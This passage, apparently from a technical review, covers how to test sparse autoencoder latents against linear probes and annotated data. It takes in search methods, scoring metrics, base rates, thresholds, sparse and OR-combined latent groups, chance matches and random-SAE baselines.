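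An ordinary probe is not quite the best classifier in the inequality, because it is trained to minimise log loss rather than to maximise F1. The usual cut-off, a probability of 0.5, is rarely the best one for F1. If $P$ examples are positive and the probe labels $M$ examples positive, $T$ of them correctly, then $F_1 = 2T/(P+M)$. Labelling one more example positive, when it is positive with probability $p$, adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 if $p$ is more than half the current F1. A probe with an F1 of 0.8 should therefore label examples positive from a probability of about 0.4, and one with an F1 of 0.4 from about 0.2. With the usual cut-off, a probe for a rare concept can score below a latent just because it labels too few examples positive, and choosing the cut-off on validation data fixes this.

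TopK SAEs are an exception, because a latent fires only when its score is among the $k$ highest. Suppose a latent scores 2.0 on two tokens, but $k$ other latents score higher on the second. The latent then fires only on the first token. Its firing doesn't depend on a single linear boundary, so in principle it could outperform every linear probe.

The inequality also doesn't cover AUC, because ties among the examples on which a latent is inactive can raise its AUC if the underlying scores would have ranked those examples in the wrong order. It doesn't cover a latent's highest value over a whole text either, because that value is not a linear function of any single token's activations.

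Finally, the inequality is not guaranteed to hold on new data. Emneby and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-7B to predict people's birth years, on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of 1. Without regularisation, the error rose from 0.05 on the training data to 0.38 on held-out data. With regularisation, it barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28. A latent's weights are trained without labels, so they can't overfit the labels in this way, and a latent may outperform a probe when there are few labelled examples. But latents are not generally more robust. When Kantamneni and colleagues changed the test texts of eight datasets, for example by translating them, classifiers built on latents often performed worse than ordinary probes.

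If a ReLU or JumpReLU latent clearly beats the probe on test data, the tester should first suspect a problem with the probe. More training data, a different cut-off or a better value of $\lambda$ may reverse the result.

### Word identity and other confounds

A probe can score well without detecting the concept, for example by memorising which words have which tag. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the random-tag control that Bondielli and colleagues later used. They gave each word one random tag from the usual 45, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

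Hewitt and Liang tested linear probes and small neural networks on two layers of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Layer | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 2 | 97.0% | 88.2% | 8.8 |

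The two kinds of probe are nearly equally accurate on the real tags, but the network is much better at memorising random ones. This is a good reason to use a linear probe, although even the linear probe learned most of the random tags. Restricting its weight matrix to rank 10 lowered its accuracy to 64.0% on the random tags, but by only 0.2 points on the real ones.

Choosing a layer only by the probe's accuracy can favour layers where memorising is easy. In these results, layer 1 gives the higher accuracy, but Hewitt and Liang suggest that this may be because word identity is easier to read there.

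*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because the random task is unlike real grammar. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always has the same tag in the control task, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. Its prompting method got 74.48% of them right, although other tests suggested that the method relied little on learning by the probe itself. Selectivity is therefore more useful for comparing similar probes than for calculating how much of a score is due to memorisation.

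The tester can adapt the control to other confounds. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average AUC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

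Such controls only catch confounds that somebody has thought of. For Marks and Tegmark, the obvious one was probability, since true statements are often likely text. In their statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. Inserting "not" changed the correlation to −0.63, because the model still gave "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Training on both the original and negated statements made the probes generalise better. Probes trained only to separate likely from unlikely text did well on some of the true-or-false datasets and worse than chance on others.

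### Information that the model does not use

Even a probe without confounds shows only that the information is readable, not that the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether the language model BERT uses a property by removing information about it. They trained a linear classifier to detect the property, removed the directions it used from the activations, and repeated this until no linear classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well the model could still predict words.

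Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%. A probe detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label, but removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy did not predict how much removing the property affected word prediction. Elazar and colleagues removed the information just before the final prediction, so BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

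The repeated removal is also crude. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the experiment for fine-grained parts of speech and had to remove 765 directions. BERT's accuracy fell to 15%, but it fell to 5% when they removed 765 random directions, so the drop was not evidence that BERT uses part-of-speech information. Using differences between class means instead, they had to remove only 45 directions. Accuracy then fell to 65%, compared with 94% for 45 random directions, which is much better evidence that BERT uses the information.

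A probe's direction can also have little effect because of how the researcher trained it. Emneby and colleagues analysed probes that predict a number. They described the activations with directions that are uncorrelated with each other, and showed that the probe's weight on each one is

$$w_v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(v, f)}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n}.$$

Here $\mathrm{cov}(v,f)$ is the covariance between the activations along direction $v$ and the quantity $f$ that the probe predicts, and $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance along $v$. Without regularisation, a direction that hardly varies can get a large weight even when its covariance with $f$ is small. For example, a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001 give a weight of 10. Setting $\lambda/n = 1$ reduces the weight to about 0.001.

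In a small transformer, the unregularised probe predicted more accurately than the regularised one, even on held-out data, but changing the activations along the unregularised probe's direction had almost no effect on the output. A held-out test would therefore not have revealed the problem. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing $\lambda$ based on how much such changes affect the output, but their theory does not cover logistic regression, and they tested only one large language model.

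An SAE can leave out a direction that hardly varies with almost no increase in its reconstruction error. A weakly regularised probe may still use that direction. The gap between probe and latent then looks larger than it would if the probe relied only on information that the model uses.

A statistically significant score also does not show that a direction affects the model's behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a direction in a small Qwen model that scored 0.632, significantly better than chance, but removing it did not change the model's behaviour. In a second model, removing a direction that scored 0.710 also had no effect. In a third, removing one that scored 0.778 reduced changes of answer by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a general threshold for the score.

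### Supervised dictionaries

A probe is a reference for one concept. For a whole task, researchers can use labels to build a small dictionary of directions and compare an SAE with that. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had identified the attention heads that solve this task, which are components that move information between tokens. Makelov and colleagues described each sentence by three attributes: the name that appears once (IO, for indirect object), the repeated name (S, for subject), and which of the two comes first (Pos). They then approximated a head's activations as a sum,

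$$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}},$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average over all sentences. The vector for "IO is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where Mary is the indirect object, minus $\bar{a}$. It has the same direction as the difference of means for that name. With unlimited data, all the vectors for an attribute are zero exactly when logistic regression can do no better than a constant guess.

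This works when the attributes are independent, as they are in these sentences. Otherwise, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the vectors together by least squares, as *SAGE* (2024) later did when evaluating larger SAEs. Makelov and colleagues computed the vectors from 20,000 sentences and validated them on another 5,000.

The dictionary allows tests that a probe does not. One is to replace the activations with the sum and check whether the model can still do the task. Another is to subtract the vector for "Mary", add the one for "Anna", and check whether the model's prediction changes as it would if the sentence had contained "Anna". The supervised dictionary did well on both. To test an SAE the same way, Makelov and colleagues allowed each edit to change two latents. They did not require the latents to match the three attributes, since an SAE might divide the information differently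 and still be useful.

The first version of Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) concluded that SAEs fell short of the supervised dictionary. The later version added newer types of SAE. Standard SAEs were still markedly worse at editing, but TopK and gated SAEs were competitive. These SAEs were trained on sentences from the task itself, unlike the SAEs people usually want to check. In a second task, which used a small model trained on children's stories, TopK SAEs trained on general stories did not match the supervised dictionary even when eight latents were changed.

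The dictionary also revealed that the SAE missed most of the subjects in one attention head, although the model represented and used both names. In the best setting, the SAE had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for 85% of the indirect objects but only 10% of the subjects. The supervised vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer than those for subjects, and when Makelov and colleagues artificially shortened them, the SAE found more of the subjects. Someone searching for good latents could easily misinterpret this failure, because a missing latent does not show that the model lacks the concept or ignores it.

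The method takes a lot of work because someone has to find the right attributes for each task without using the SAE. Natural-looking choices can fail. For example, describing the same sentences by their first, second and third names approximated the model's behaviour poorly. Most of the tasks so far also use fixed sentence templates. A linear probe remains the more practical reference for concepts in ordinary text.

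## Finding the latent for a concept and scoring the match

If a latent already has a description, testers check how well its firings match the annotated data. If they have only a concept, they search the whole dictionary for the latent whose firings best match that concept's annotations.

When the tester checks one latent chosen in advance, a low score is direct evidence against the latent's description. When the tester searches thousands of latents for the best match and even that one scores low, the SAE probably has no single latent for the concept as annotated. Because the search selects for high scores, part of the best match's score is luck unless the tester measures it on new examples.

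A search can also expose a wrong description. Kantamneni and colleagues searched for the best latent for each of their datasets and had GPT-4o describe it. The best latent for Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but GPT-4o described it as "names of researchers and scientific authors", which they judged to be wrong. For headlines published during the Obama administration, the best latent had an AUC of 0.782 and seemed to fire on strings of numbers, so they suspected an accidental pattern in the data. The scores alone can't distinguish a wrong description from an accidental pattern, so someone has to read the texts on which the latent fires.

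### Four ways to search

The quickest search compares directions. If $w$ is the probe direction and $e_i$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(e_i, w) = \frac{e_i \cdot w}{\lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}.$$

Encoder similarity is the cosine similarity between a latent's encoder direction and the probe's direction. It is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, so it measures whether the latent responds to the same pattern in the activations as the probe. Once the probe exists, a single matrix multiplication ranks every latent. Chanin and colleagues chose this method for first letters because it is simple and takes little compute. But it ignores the latent's offset and threshold. A latent with the probe's direction will still have low recall if its threshold is so high that most positive examples fall below it. Any mistakes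 the probe has learned also affect the search.

Decoder similarity replaces $e_i$ with the decoder direction $d_i$. It measures what the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires, not when it fires. If $z_i$ is the latent's value and $p$ is the probe direction scaled to length one, the latent adds

$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot p)$$

along the probe direction. Karvonen and colleagues use this product to work out how much of a first letter's representation comes from each latent. The similarity alone leaves out $z_i$. If all decoder directions have length one, a latent with a similarity of 0.1 and a value of 50 adds as much as one with a similarity of 0.5 and a value of 10.

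A simple case from a proof by Chanin and colleagues shows how far the two similarities can diverge. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction $f_1$ and the word "short" by a direction $f_2$, both of length one and at right angles. On "sun" the activations are $f_1$, and on "short" they are $f_1 + f_2$. Consider an SAE with these two latents and no offsets:

| | Encoder | Decoder | Encoder similarity to $f_1$ | Decoder similarity to $f_1$ | Value on "sun" | Value on "short" |
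|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | $f_1 - f_2$ | $f_1$ | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| Latent 2 | $f_2$ | $f_1 + f_2$ | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |

Latent 1 has perfect decoder similarity to "starts with S" but doesn't fire on "short". Latent 2 detects only one word, yet its decoder similarity to "starts with S" is 0.71. Comparing encoders is therefore a better way to find a detector. Decoder similarity is more useful for predicting how changing the latent's value will affect the model.

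A third method needs no probe. The tester runs the SAE on the annotated data and subtracts each latent's average value on the negative examples from its average on the positive ones:

$$\Delta_i = \mu_i^{+} - \mu_i^{-}.$$

Karvonen and colleagues select latents by the largest difference, because the method is simple and earlier work on neurons found it about as good as more complicated ones. But the difference depends on how large a latent's values are. Suppose one latent fires on every text, with an average of 10 on positive examples and 6 on negative ones. Another has a value of 1 on every positive example and never fires on a negative one. The second latent is a perfect detector, but its difference is only 1, while the first latent's is 4. A large difference is therefore better for making a shortlist than for choosing a single latent. Kantamneni and colleagues kept the 128 latents with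 the largest differences for each dataset and then tested each one separately.

They ranked latents by the absolute value of the difference, so the shortlist also contained latents that fire more when the concept is absent. Their best latent for whether a historical figure is male had the description "references to female individuals". It predicts the label well, but it would be wrong to call it a latent for men. A tester who wants a latent that fires more when the concept is present should keep only positive differences.

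The fourth method, k=1 probing, fits a classifier to the latents' values. Gao and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression to each latent, with one weight and one offset, and chose the latent with the lowest loss. Chanin and colleagues instead trained one probe on all latents with L1 regularisation and chose the latent with the largest positive weight. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most of them to zero. This version requires only one fit, but each latent's weight depends on the other latents. If two latents fire on nearly the same examples, the probe may give most of the weight to one of them. A latent with small values also needs a large weight, which the penalty discourages.

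For first letters, choosing a latent by encoder similarity and by k=1 probing led to nearly identical F1 scores. Chanin and colleagues suggest that any reasonable method would find the same latent in most of these cases, since one usually stands out. The agreement is therefore reassuring about the methods only for concepts with a clear best latent. For a vaguer concept, the tester can run several searches and compare the latents they find on new data.

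Every method also depends on the negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of looking for a unit that detects politicians. If the data contain only names of politicians and of other people, a unit for politics in general will score just as well. If the negative examples are random tokens, a unit for people will score well, because few random tokens refer to people. The tester needs negative examples that include both people who are not politicians and political text that does not name a politician.

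### Four scores and what they leave out

To calculate F1, the tester picks a threshold $\tau$ and counts the latent as firing if $z_i > \tau$. With $TP$ correct firings, $FP$ false ones and $FN$ missed positive examples,

$$F_1(\tau) = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

F1 is the same whether precision is 0.9 and recall is 0.5 or the reverse, although the two cases suggest different corrections to the description. Its chance level also depends on the share of positive examples. A latent that always fires has an F1 of 0.67 if half the examples are positive and 0.02 if 1% are. F1 also treats all firings above the threshold the same, however strong they are. Gao and colleagues had this problem with on/off scores of descriptions. Some of their latents fired so often that almost any simple pattern seemed to describe them.

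Correlation takes the strength of the firing into account. If $\pi$ is the share of positive examples and $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the latent's values, its correlation with a yes-or-no annotation is

$$r_i = \frac{(\mu_i^{+} - \mu_i^{-})\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}}{s_i}.$$

This is the difference in means, corrected for how much the latent varies. In the earlier example, the perfect detector with a difference of 1 would have a correlation of 1. Correlation is lower when a latent's strength varies among the positive examples. Suppose half the examples are positive, and a latent has a value of 1 on 90% of them, 20 on the other 10%, and 0 on all negative examples. It separates positive from negative examples perfectly, but its correlation is only 0.34. A low correlation can therefore mean that the latent tracks something in addition to the concept, such as how prominent the concept is in the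 text.

AUC depends only on the order of the values. For a random positive example with value $z_i^{+}$ and a random negative one with value $z_i^{-}$,

$$\text{AUC}_i = P(z_i^{+} > z_i^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(z_i^{+} = z_i^{-}).$$

A latent can fire on every example and still have an AUC of 1, as long as it fires more strongly on every positive example than on any negative one. A high AUC is therefore evidence that the latent's values contain information about the concept, but not that the latent fires only on the concept.

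The last score is the loss of the one-latent logistic probe:

$$L_i = \min_{w,\,b}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[y_j \log \sigma(w z_{ij} + b) + (1-y_j)\log\big(1-\sigma(w z_{ij} + b)\big)\Big].$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the value of latent $i$ on example $j$, and $y_j$ is the annotation. The loss depends on how accurate the predicted probabilities are, not only on whether the predicted labels are correct. It doesn't show the sign of $w$, so a latent for women can again score best in the search for a latent for men. The lowest loss achievable without using the latent depends on the share of positive examples. This baseline is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ on balanced data but only 0.056 if 1% of examples are positive, so the tester should always report it next to the loss.

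Gao and colleagues computed the score from each latent's value before the activation function, which sets most values to zero. A latent can therefore get credit for how it ranks examples on which it never fires. Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, used the sparse values after the activation function, which is fairer for checking a description of when a latent fires.

Their results are also a reason not to use the loss as a general measure of quality. They trained SAEs to share one set of latents between several image and text models, and tested them on 432 image labels. On one image model, their full method predicted the labels slightly less well than a simplified version (an average loss of 0.535, compared with 0.499). But it was much better at sharing latents between models, which was the SAE's purpose. The labels of a latent's strongest examples had an overlap of 0.80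 from one model to another, compared with 0.26 for the simplified version.

### How a base rate changes the scores

Suppose a latent fires on 95% of positive examples and 1% of negative ones. If half of 10,000 examples are positive, it fires correctly on 4,750 and wrongly on 50. If only 1% are positive, it fires correctly on 95 and wrongly on 99. The table treats the latent as an on/off signal.

| Score | 50% positive | 1% positive |
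|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Correlation | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| AUC | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Loss of the one-latent probe | 0.128 | 0.018 |
| Loss without the latent | 0.693 | 0.056 |

Precision falls while recall and AUC stay the same, as with the imaginary "starts with S" latent. F1 and correlation also fall, but the raw loss improves because rare labels are easier to guess. The latent removes 82% of the baseline loss on the balanced data and 68% on the imbalanced data.

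AUC is therefore safer for comparing latents across datasets with different shares of positive examples, but it does not show that about half of the latent's firings in the second dataset are false positives.

### Firing at all, or firing strongly

The simplest threshold is zero. The tester does not have to choose a value, and zero tests the literal claim that the latent fires on this concept and not on other things. Klotz and colleagues deliberately use zero because an on/off score penalises a latent that responds weakly to one concept and strongly to another, which they see as a failure to separate the two.

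The argument for a higher threshold is that many latents fire weakly on unrelated inputs, and weak firings add little to the reconstruction. Suppose a latent's value is above zero on 98% of positive examples and 10% of negative ones, and above 2 on 90% of positives and 0.5% of negatives. On balanced data, the F1 is 0.94 with either threshold. If only 1% of examples are positive, the F1 is 0.16 with a threshold of zero and 0.75 with a threshold of 2. The choice of threshold may therefore seem unimportant on a balanced test set but matter a great deal in ordinary text.

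Tuning a threshold uses the labels, so the tester has to choose it on validation data, as with the probe's cut-off. The threshold also changes what the tester can claim about the latent. If the latent matches the concept well only when activations above 2 are counted, the result supports the description "fires strongly on words starting with S", and anyone who uses that description needs to know the threshold.

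Raising the threshold can only remove firings. This can improve precision, but it can also lower recall by turning weak hits into misses, and it can't recover positive examples on which the latent's value is zero. In a small artificial SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained, one latent had a value of 1.00 when its feature occurred alone and 0.22 when a related feature occurred with it. Both count as hits at a threshold of zero, but the second is a miss at 0.5. If the F1 changes a lot between zero and the tuned threshold, it is best to report both scores.

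### Adding latents to a sparse probe

Sometimes no single latent matches a concept, but a few together do. A k-sparse probe tests this by selecting $k$ latents, fitting a logistic regression to their values alone, and scoring it on new examples.

Selecting the latents is the hard part, because an SAE with 65,536 latents has about 47 trillion possible groups of three, too many to try. Gurnee and colleagues compared several shortcuts for selecting neurons. The fastest takes the $k$ neurons with the largest differences in means. Adaptive thresholding, which they recommend for trying many values of $k$, starts with many neurons, fits a probe, keeps the neurons with the largest weights, and repeats this with fewer neurons each time. They also used an algorithm that can find a provably optimal set, but it is practical only for small $k$, and they first narrowed the candidates by difference in means.

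The tester then raises $k$ and measures the change in F1. Chanin and colleagues count a concept as split between latents if one more latent raises the F1 by more than 0.03. In a typical split, such as the one between upper- and lower-case L, the second latent added about 0.08, and later ones added less than 0.01 each. They say any cut-off between 0.01 and 0.05 works well, but they tested this only on first letters.

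A score that keeps rising slowly as the probe uses more units suggests that no small group of units represents the concept. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that distinguish true from false statements, small groups did poorly, and accuracy kept improving until it reached 90% at about 1,024 neurons. They suspect that the probe was combining many signs of an unexpected ending instead of detecting falsehood.

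A match from a large group of latents is weaker evidence for any one latent's description. Kantamneni and colleagues used 16 latents when they wanted a probe that was easy to interpret and 128 when they wanted the best performance. With 128 weights, a probe can use latents that have little to do with the concept. Even in a probe with two latents, the second may have a negative weight and only cancel the first one's false firings. If adding the second latent raises F1, it is useful to the probe, but the tester has to check its weight and the examples it fires on before calling it part of the concept.

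### Building a group by logical OR

Klotz and colleagues propose a method without weights. A group of latents counts as firing if at least one of its members fires, so each latent can cover some of the concept's cases. Simply taking the latents with the best individual scores doesn't work well, because they often cover the same cases. Their algorithm, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, adds one latent at a time:

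1. Start with an empty group and treat every positive example as uncovered.
2. Find the latent that best matches the uncovered positive examples. Everything else counts as negative, including positive examples that the group already covers.
3. Add this latent to the group by logical OR, and calculate the group's F1 against the full annotation.
4. If the F1 has risen, keep the latent, mark the positive examples on which it fires as covered, and return to step 2. Otherwise, leave it out and stop.

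The tester can also limit the size of the group. Klotz and colleagues use a limit of three, beyond which their scores hardly improved. (Their formula for the final score prints a logical AND, but the algorithm uses OR.)

Step 2 uses a variant of F1 that can favour precision:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2) \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\beta^2 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

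With $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary F1. The default is $\beta = 0.5$, which gives precision more weight than recall. One latent doesn't need high recall if others can cover the remaining cases, but adding more latents to the group can't remove its false firings.

In an imaginary set of 100 texts, 10 are about pets: five about dogs, three about cats and two about rabbits. The SAE has four relevant latents. The last three columns give each latent's $F_{0.5}$ in step 2 of each round.

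| Latent | Pet texts | Other texts | F1 alone | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 5 dog | 0 | 0.67 | **0.83** | 0 | 0 |
| Dog breeds | 4 dog | 0 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Cats | 3 cat | 1 (about lions) | 0.43 | 0.58 | **0.71** | 0 |
| Animals | 5 dog, 3 cat, 1 rabbit | 7 (one about lions) | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.29 | **0.08** |

In the first round, the algorithm picks "dogs", which gives the group an F1 of 0.67. A search by ordinary F1 would have picked "animals", despite its seven false firings. "Dogs" covers the five dog texts, so "dog breeds" would add no new ones and its score drops to zero.

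In the second round, "cats" matches the remaining five texts best. With it added, the group fires on nine texts, eight of them correctly, and its F1 rises to 0.84. Only "animals" fires on either of the two remaining texts, which are about rabbits. Adding it would cover one of them but also cause six more false firings, lowering the F1 to 0.69. The algorithm therefore stops with "dogs" and "cats". The two latents with the best individual F1 scores, "animals" and "dogs", would together have reached only 0.69.

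The stopping rule becomes stricter as the group's F1 rises. Adding a latent raises the F1 if the share of correct firings among the examples it adds is more than half the current F1. For "cats", this share was 3 in 4, well above the required 0.33. For "animals", it was 1 in 7, below the required 0.42. When a group's F1 is 0.20, a latent can join even if nearly 90% of the firings it adds are wrong. The tester should therefore check the final F1 and not assume that every latent in a low-scoring group represents the concept.

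Logical OR works when each latent covers different cases, but not when every case needs several latents at once, as with the "striped belly" that Klotz and colleagues describe. Combining a latent for stripes and one for bellies with OR would also pick out a bird with striped wings and a bird with a plain belly. A k-sparse probe with two latents can require both to fire. For example, if each latent has a value of 1 when it fires and a weight of 1, a cut-off of 1.5 is reached only when both fire.

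## Ruling out chance matches and noisy scores

When a search covers thousands of latents, the best one can match the annotations fairly well by luck, even if the SAE does not represent the concept.

### The best of many unrelated latents

Suppose none of an SAE's $m$ latents has anything to do with a concept, and the tester measures each latent's correlation with the annotations on $n$ examples. With unlimited data, every correlation would be zero. On a finite sample, each one varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the correlations are roughly normal and independent of each other, the largest is on average about

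$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}}.$$

For 16,384 latents, the formula gives a best chance correlation of 0.44 on 100 examples and 0.044 on 10,000. These estimates are slightly too high, and a more exact calculation gives about 0.40 and 0.04. The number of examples matters much more than the size of the dictionary. With a million latents, the best chance correlation on 10,000 examples would be 0.05.

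These assumptions rarely hold exactly. Many latents in an SAE fire on similar inputs, so there are fewer independent candidates and the best chance correlation is lower. Rare concepts raise it. Suppose 10 of 10,000 examples are positive, and each latent fires on 10 random examples. A latent that fires on just one positive example has a correlation of 0.10 with the concept, and about 160 of the 16,384 latents would do this. In about half of such searches, at least one latent would fire on two positive examples and reach 0.20, about five times what the normal approximation predicts. For a rare concept, the number of positive examples therefore matters more than the total number of examples.

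A tester can also measure the chance level by shuffling the annotations among the examples and repeating the whole search, perhaps 200 times. The best score from each repeat shows how high a latent can score by chance, given how often these latents fire and how much they overlap. If each annotation applies to a whole text, the tester should shuffle annotations between texts rather than between tokens, because tokens from the same text are not independent.

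The simplest protection is to choose the latent on one set of examples and score it on another. A latent unrelated to the concept may score well on the first set by chance, but its correlation on 10,000 new examples will be between about −0.02 and 0.02 in 95% of cases. Chance also raises the scores of real matches during the search, and the drop in score between the two sets shows roughly by how much. This only works if the tester uses the second set once, because choosing another latent after a disappointing score makes the second set part of the search.

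### Matching on nuisance variables

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues followed this approach in their neutrino study and set their rules and thresholds before each test. They searched 1,024 latents on about 70,000 events. A latent qualified only if it had an AUC of at least 0.75 on these events and passed several comparisons between similar events.

One search was for a latent that separates clean events, which have few flagged pulses, from events dominated by flagged pulses. The best, latent 640, had an AUC of 0.913 in the search and 0.911 on new events. The search used so many events that luck had contributed almost nothing to the first score.

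Confounds were a bigger problem. Events dominated by flagged pulses also tend to be dimmer, so a latent that detects brightness would also separate the two groups. The researchers therefore compared clean events with flagged ones that had similar values of five nuisance variables, quantities that might explain the match instead of the concept. The variables were the number of pulses, the total charge, the number of unflagged pulses, and the two angles of the neutrino's true direction. The table lists some of the candidates, with each latent's AUC in the search and its lowest AUC in the matched comparisons.

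| Latent | Candidate for | AUC in the search | Lowest AUC after matching | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | Clean events | 0.913 | 0.818 | Passed |
| 1006 | Clean events | 0.698 | 0.699 | Kept as secondary |
| 751 | Clean events | 0.631 | 0.550 | Rejected |
| 946 | Clean events | 0.601 | 0.510 | Rejected |
| 195 | Flagged events | 0.832 | 0.827 | Passed |
| 261 | Flagged events | 0.661 | 0.642 | Rejected |

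After matching, latent 946 was hardly better than guessing. Anyone looking only at its top examples would still have accepted it, because clean events were 15 times as common among its strongest activations as in the whole sample, the same ratio as for latent 640.

Latent 261 is harder to judge. Matching barely lowered its AUC, and flagged events were 19 times as common among its strongest activations as overall. But it fires on only 2.4% of events, and a latent that misses most of a concept's cases can't have a high AUC. It failed as a latent for flagged events in general, though it might pass as a latent for some subtype.

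Matching can also correct a description. Latent 640 separated bright clean events from dim clean ones with an AUC of 0.821, so Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues describe it as a latent for bright, clean events rather than clean events in general. Latent 973 looked like a brightness detector because its average activation rose steadily with total charge, but it separated individual high-charge events from low-charge ones with an AUC of only 0.532.

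Some confounds are too closely correlated with the concept for matching to work. For latent 195, the researchers could not match events on the number of unflagged pulses, because that number almost determines which group an event belongs to.

They also repeated the analysis on four SAEs that differed only in their random seed. All four had a latent for clean events, and it passed every control in three of them. The latent for flagged events passed in only one SAE, and another SAE had no such latent. The description of latent 195 could still be correct, but the same latent shouldn't be expected in another SAE trained on the same model.

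### SAEs with random parts

Testing on new data protects against luck in the choice of examples. But a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents may also contain a useful direction by luck, and that latent will keep its score on new data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs with some parts fixed at random values to find out how much this matters. Each SAE for Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 latents.

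The table shows how accurately one or five latents predict a text's label, averaged over several classification tasks. Guessing would give 0.50.

| SAE | What is random | One latent | Five latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Only the starting values | 0.721 | 0.849 |
| Frozen decoder | All decoder directions | 0.692 | 0.797 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Decoder directions, which must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting values | 0.659 | 0.723 |
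| Frozen encoder | All encoder directions; training sets only the thresholds and the decoder | 0.638 | 0.731 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise the comparison of 0.69 against 0.72. They also report that descriptions of latents from the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 in the usual automatic test, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. They conclude that current metrics can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

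The probing result is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 was not statistically significant, but each average came from only three seeds, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Second, trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 single-latent comparisons across all the models, layers and SAE types in this analysis. At layer 19 of the same model, the trained SAE scored 0.806 and the best partly random one scored 0.758.

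Second, the SAE that scored 0.69 has a trained encoder, and the encoder determines when a latent fires. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the latents of a trained SAE, and the accuracy of five-latent probes changed only from 0.858 to 0.857. Freezing the decoder therefore affects probing only by changing how the encoder trains. The SAE with a frozen encoder is a better baseline for detection, and the gap between its score and the trained SAE's is 0.08 for one-latent probes. Chanin also tested an SAE with random weights and about the same L0 as the trained one, and its five-latent probes scored 0.744.

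Random encoders still do much better than guessing, partly because the dictionary is so large. By the same reasoning as for correlations, the best of 73,728 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with any given direction. This overlap is small, but texts in two languages or on two topics probably differ along many directions, so a random latent has many chances to pick up some of the difference.

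Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs recover known features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE as many latents as there were features. In the more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others recovered almost none.

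These numbers depend on the artificial data, which has 32 features per dimension. TopK's advantage also did not appear in a real language model, where partly random TopK SAEs again came close to trained ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has a latent for a given concept, especially a rare one.

Another baseline is an SAE trained on a transformer with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that such SAEs still produce interpretable features. The random transformer's activations depend on the tokens it receives, so an SAE could find a latent for a particular word even though the transformer has learned nothing. If a latent for a concept appears equally clearly in this baseline, its existence is not evidence that the real model learned the concept.

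### What a high baseline means for one latent

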